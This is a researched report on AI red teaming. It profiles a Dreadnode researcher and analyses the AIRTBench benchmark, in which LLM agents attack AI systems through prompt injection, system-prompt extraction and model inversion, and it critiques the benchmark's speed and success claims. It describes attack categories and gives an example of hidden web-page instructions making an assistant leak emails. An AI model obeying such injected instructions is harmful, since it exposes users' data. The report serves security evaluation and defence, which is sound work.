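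The vote and the incident data differed most on prompt injection and misinformation. Volunteers voted prompt injection first, but on incidents alone it wouldn't have made the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The team says this is because companies work hard to stop it, so fewer clean examples reach public databases. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, and it rose from ninth to seventh on the list.

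The explanation for prompt injection is plausible, but the incident count can't confirm it, because the count would also be low if experts had exaggerated the danger. Some attacks may also be hard to recognise in the records. If hidden instructions in a web page make an assistant leak a customer's emails, whoever reports the incident may see the leak but never find the instructions. To distinguish between these possibilities, the team would need to know how often attackers try prompt injection and how often they succeed, but public incident databases rarely include failed attempts.

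Giving the incidents a quarter of the weight is therefore reasonable. That moved misinformation up two places without removing from the list an attack that nobody can reliably prevent. The split is a judgement, and a different one could have changed the order.

Incident data doesn't solve Dawson's problem of context, since a company can't learn which risks it faces from an average across thousands of cases. The 2026 team does agree with him that companies shouldn't stop at the list. It tells companies whose models can use tools and act on their own to also consult a separate OWASP list for AI agents, because neither list covers everything by itself.

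Wilson led the 2026 edition with Rock Lambros, according to Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*. OWASP's announcement (2026) calls Wilson the list's founder and doesn't mention Dawson. Hundreds of people contributed, so Dawson may have been one of them, but there is no good evidence that he had a leading role in this edition.

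## Dreadnode and the AIRTBench benchmark

Dreadnode makes software for attacking AI systems and for using AI to attack other systems. According to the directory CybersecTools, its co-founders are chief executive Will Pearce and chief technology officer Nick Landers, and its investors include In-Q-Tel, which invests for US intelligence agencies. Dreadnode also runs Crucible, a free website where people practise attacks on AI. According to Stackforce, Dawson joined Dreadnode in October 2024 as Staff AI Security Researcher.

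On Bare Knuckles and Brass Tacks, Dawson described the job as "using AI and abusing AI". He said he attacks models himself, and what he learns goes into a red teaming product called Spyglass. He also builds software that lets AI agents, which are models that plan and act on their own, attempt attacks. He said he took the job partly to work for the chief executive, whom he considers a role model.

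### Other jobs, and the sale of Dreadnode

Dawson has held other jobs alongside Dreadnode. In January 2025 he founded Offsecmoose, a consultancy that tests AI applications and ordinary websites, sometimes as a subcontractor to other security firms. In June 2025 he began freelance penetration testing for Bugcrowd, on targets ranging from mobile apps to cloud systems. He was also a technical expert for the European Commission from December 2024 to August 2025. Stackforce tags that role with AI red teaming but lists no duties. If these dates are right, he held four positions in summer 2025, so some must have been part-time.

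On 3 November 2026 the security company CrowdStrike announced that it would buy Dreadnode. CrowdStrike (2026) plans to add Dreadnode's automated testing of models, applications and agents to its Falcon platform. The deal had not closed by 9 November, according to Agent Security Index's *Best AI Red Teaming Tools in 2026* (2026).

It is unclear whether Dawson still worked there by then. Stackforce's copy of his profile, from about April 2026, lists the job as current. In June, Dreadnode's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, still listed him as a member, but companies don't always remove people who leave. The header of the Stackforce copy lists him as "Co-Founder" without naming a company. That may refer to Offsecmoose, or it may be a mistake, as the header also wrongly places him in Florida.

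### How AIRTBench works

Dawson told the podcast that research papers overwhelmed him at first, and that he used to paste their equations into GPT and ask it to explain them as if he were five. In June 2025 he was first author of a paper himself. *AIRTBench* tested whether an LLM can do an AI red teamer's work without human help. His co-authors were Rob Mulla, Dreadnode's head of data science, Landers, and the research engineer Shane Caldwell.

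The benchmark consists of 70 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges from Crucible. In each one, the player has to obtain a hidden string, the flag, from an AI system. The player can send the system requests but can't see how it works inside.

A model starts with the same description and starter code that human players get. It writes Python that runs in a Jupyter notebook, a tool for running code piece by piece, and sees the output of each piece before writing the next. The run ends when the model submits the right flag or reaches 100 steps. Crucible checks the flag automatically, so nobody has to judge whether an attack worked.

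Dawson's team tested twelve models and gave all but one ten runs at each challenge. GPT-4.5 got about five runs per challenge because OpenAI withdrew it partway through.

The team reports two scores. The suite success rate is the share of challenges that a model solved at least once. The overall success rate is the share of all its runs that succeeded. For example, if a model had ten runs at each of two challenges and solved one every time and the other only once, its suite rate would be 100% and its overall rate 55%.

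| Model | Challenges solved, of 70 | Suite success rate | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43 | 61.4% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39 | 55.7% | 34.3% |
| GPT-4.5 | 34 | 48.6% | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 29 | 41.4% | 26.9% |
| Llama 4 17B | 7 | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The overall rate is the better guide to a model's reliability, because the suite rate also depends on how many tries each model gets. This is unfair to GPT-4.5, which came third on suite rate but beat Gemini on overall rate. With ten runs, it might have solved a few more challenges.

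Claude succeeded in 328 of its 700 runs. It was fairly consistent on the 43 challenges it solved at least once, succeeding in between seven and eight of every ten runs. The other eleven models solved only three challenges that Claude did not, bringing the total to 46. No model solved the remaining 24.

### Results by difficulty and category

Claude succeeded in 65.1% of its runs on easy challenges, 31.7% on medium ones and 14.0% on hard ones. The averages for all models were 31.7%, 10.7% and 1.8%. There were only ten hard challenges, and nine of Claude's fourteen successful runs on them were on a single challenge, so its 14.0% success rate is weak evidence of a general ability to solve hard problems.

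Models did best in some very small categories, such as model extraction, which had one challenge. Among the larger categories, they did well at prompt injection, where Claude succeeded in 62% of runs. Models did much worse at system exploitation (attacking the software around a model) and model inversion (using a model's answers to work out information inside it).

The models also did badly at getting a model to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from its developer. The team rated all three of these challenges easy. Between 22% and 31% of the people who tried each one succeeded, while the models succeeded in two of roughly 345 runs.

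Some models failed because of syntax errors. A model had to put its code between special tags, and Qwen 32B made syntax errors in 697 of its 700 runs. Its overall score of 0.6% is therefore very little evidence of whether it understands attacks. Dawson's team doesn't claim that its software draws out each model's best performance, and a version that tolerated more errors would probably have raised several scores.

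### Mistakes in the summary

The paper's abstract says even the best models scored below 26% on model inversion and system exploitation, but the detailed results list Claude at 32% on inversion and exactly 26% on exploitation. Claude reached 32% because it solved two of the five inversion challenges in eight of ten runs each and never solved the other three.

Five of the eight frontier models, meaning the leading commercial ones, had some success at inversion, although Dawson (2025) writes in his blog post about the benchmark, *Do LLM Agents Have AI Red Team Capabilities?*, that most had none.

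The paper also gives average success rates "across all models" of 49% for prompt injection, 11% for inversion and 7% for exploitation. Those figures match the averages for only the six best models. A simple average over all twelve gives about 31%, 5% and 4.5%. The mistake makes the models look more capable, but the three categories stay in the same order, with prompt injection far ahead.

The claim that frontier models are "far outpacing" open-source ones depends on whether DeepSeek R1 counts as open-source. In the abstract, the best truly open-source model is Llama 4 17B, which solved 7 challenges. But DeepSeek R1, which the paper lists as open, solved 29, more than three of the frontier models did. Anyone can download DeepSeek R1, so its score is more relevant to a company worried about attackers.

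Failed runs cost an average of $8.91, about ten times the $0.89 average for successful ones. Dawson infers that models can't recognise a hopeless approach and abandon it, but his experiment can't support that conclusion. His team had set the software so that a model could not give up before its hundredth step, so the failed runs would have been long and expensive even if the models had recognised early on that they were stuck.

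The experiment cost nearly $58,000 in model fees, more than half of it for GPT-4.5. Dawson told the podcast that his chief executive was always challenging him to spend more on running models.

### Five thousand times faster

The paper's boldest claim is that models solve in minutes what takes people hours or days, and that they are over 5,000 times faster on hard challenges. Dawson repeats it in the blog post. The human averages go up to 2,440 hours, more than a year of full-time work, and it is hard to believe that people spent that long on a puzzle on a free website.

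Dawson and colleagues don't define the human times where they report them. Two months earlier, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) had published times from the same website and explained their method in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. They counted from a player's first submission to the successful one, including all breaks, and called the result "total calendar time". By this measure, a player who tries a challenge for ten minutes and returns to solve it a month later has taken a month. AIRTBench probably uses the same measure, since both papers count 26 players for a challenge called popcorn and the average times are 77.2 and 77.3 hours.

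Averages make the problem worse because a few such people can raise them enormously. For a challenge called whatistheflag4, the earlier paper's table lists an average of 321 hours for people working by hand, while its text gives 3.9 minutes, presumably the median. Claude needed 5.2 minutes, so it was probably a little slower than a typical person who solved the challenge. Yet the human average in AIRTBench, 11.5 hours, would make Claude about 130 times faster.

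The 5,000-fold claim looks strongest on the turtle challenge. Only 4 of 69 people solved it, in an average of 1,296.5 hours, or 54 days. Claude solved it in 8.9 minutes, about 8,700 times faster. But Claude succeeded in one run out of ten, and the 8.9 minutes covers only that run. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 17B also solved it once each, and the other nine models never did.

Anyone who wanted the flag would also have had to wait through the failed runs. The paper doesn't give their length in minutes, but Claude's failed runs across the benchmark used over four times as much text as its successful turtle run. If time grew in proportion, each failed run would have lasted about 39 minutes, and all ten runs would have taken about six hours. Suppose the human solvers worked on the puzzle for four hours a week.

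| Comparison | People | Claude | Claude's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time against the successful run | 1,296.5 hours | 8.9 minutes | about 8,700 times |
| Calendar time against all ten runs | 1,296.5 hours | about 6 hours | about 220 times |
| Four hours' work a week against all ten runs | about 31 hours | about 6 hours | about 5 times |

Four hours a week is a guess, and the true advantage could be well above or below five. But a figure that falls from thousands to single digits under a reasonable guess is not good evidence about working speed.

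Palisade Research got better human times by comparing AI agents with human teams in a live hacking contest, where people have a reason to hurry. The best agents solved tasks at about the same pace as the ten best human teams, according to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*. Agents would presumably be faster than an average player, but nothing in that result suggests they would be thousands of times faster.

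Dawson's team also writes that models kept success rates comparable to people's, but this doesn't hold for every challenge. Ten of the 26 people who tried the popcorn challenge solved it, and no model did.

Price is a better argument for using the models. Claude's runs on the turtle challenge cost $4.93 each on average, so ten cost about $49, far less than a professional would charge for a day.

### Automated red teaming since AIRTBench

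People were already automating their attacks on Crucible before AIRTBench. Mulla and colleagues studied 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 users on 30 LLM challenges. The roughly 5% of users who scripted some or all of their attacks solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, while those who worked by hand solved 47.6%.

Scripts explain only part of the difference. People who write them are probably more skilled or more determined than the average visitor. Automated sessions also averaged about 470 attempts, against 8 in manual ones, so part of the advantage comes from trying more often. When manual attackers succeeded, they were usually faster. Mulla and colleagues suggest that people should come up with the ideas and let software try the variations.

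All twelve models in AIRTBench are now out of date. Dawson wrote in June 2025 that Dreadnode planned regular updates, but the dataset on Hugging Face hadn't changed a year later. According to a listing of Dreadnode's *airtbench-code* (2025), the code was edited in April 2026, but there is no sign of new results. The scores therefore show how models performed in early 2025, and newer models may have solved many of the 24 remaining challenges.

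Research on real networks suggests that benchmarks of this kind understated what AI could do even then. *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* (Jones, 2025) compares AI agents with professional penetration testers on the live network of a large organisation. An agent system called ARTEMIS came second and beat 90% of the human participants. Jones argues that CTF benchmarks lack the complexity of real systems, and that the agent software used with them is too weak to measure the true risk. The study suggests that better agent software could also have raised scores on AIRTBench, although it tested attacks on ordinary networks and doesn't show how well agents attack AI.

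Dreadnode has since turned automated AI red teaming into a product. In May 2026 some of Dawson's colleagues published a paper, which he did not co-author, on an agent that takes a goal in plain language, chooses the attacks and runs them. One operator used it to launch 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*. By July, the product's users could also attack older kinds of machine learning model from the command line without writing code, according to Dreadnode (2026).

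The 674 attacks are stronger evidence of how much work the agent saves than of how much damage it could do, because another LLM judged the results. An LLM judge can be wrong about whether an attack worked, while a flag is either right or wrong. The target was also an old model, which solved only seven challenges as an attacker in AIRTBench.

### Yearly tests and continuous tests

Dawson thinks a yearly penetration test is not enough for an AI application. He told Bare Knuckles and Brass Tacks that companies should be red teaming "twenty four seven", with automatic tests built into model development, just as developers already scan their code for flaws.

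His main reasons are that LLM applications can fail in more ways than ordinary web services and that models are unpredictable. A chatbot may leak data, but it may also insult a customer, and a company may treat either as an emergency. The same request to a model can get different answers, and a problem that developers have fixed can come back in a later version.

AIRTBench supports the point about unpredictability better than anything Dawson said on the podcast. Suppose an attack works one time in ten, as Claude's attempts at turtle did. If each try is independent, a tester who tries it once will miss the weakness 90% of the time, and one who tries it ten times will miss it about 35% of the time. A tester needs 29 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it work. A single clean result from a yearly test is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe.

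Applications also change between tests, sometimes for reasons outside a company's control. Dreadnode had to replace the models behind some of its Crucible challenges because providers had retired the old ones.

Round-the-clock testing is more than most companies need. At Claude's average price on turtle, 29 runs cost about $143, and repeating them every day would cost about $52,000 a year for one kind of attack. A small company would do better to run a large batch of tests whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the connected tools, and a smaller batch on a schedule in case the provider has changed something. Dreadnode sells automated testing, so Dawson has an interest in recommending a lot of it, though he also earns money from traditional testing through Offsecmoose and Bugcrowd.

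Dawson doesn't want to automate everything. He recommends combining in-house staff with outside specialists, because few companies employ both application security engineers and experts in fields such as chemical weapons. He also expected calls for shared evaluations, since every company was generating its own test data in isolation. AIRTBench is a step towards this, because Dreadnode published the code and the models' full responses, though the challenges still run on its own platform.

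### Agents with too much authority

Dawson's main worry about agents is excessive agency, which he had helped rate for Bugcrowd in 2023. His example on the podcast was a chatbot with access to a Jupyter kernel, the part of a notebook that runs the code. An attacker who takes control of the chatbot can also run code, and may be able to move from that machine to others on the company's network.

AIRTBench gives every model this power through a Jupyter kernel with internet access. The team runs each kernel in a container, which isolates it from the rest of the machine, and limits the resources it can use. A company that wants an agent to run code can do the same, and should also keep passwords and customer data out of the container. The internet access is harder to justify in a benchmark, because almost all the challenges are public and a model could in principle have looked up someone else's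 solution. Nothing in the paper suggests that any model did, and other researchers can check because the full responses are public.

Companies can only restrict the agents they know about. Dawson told the podcast that shadow AI, meaning AI tools that employees use without permission, is probably one of the biggest risks to companies. An employee with a deadline may paste confidential material into an unapproved tool because the approved one is worse or doesn't exist. He recommends being open with staff and giving them tools they want to use. This would probably work better than a ban, which gives employees a reason to hide what they use.
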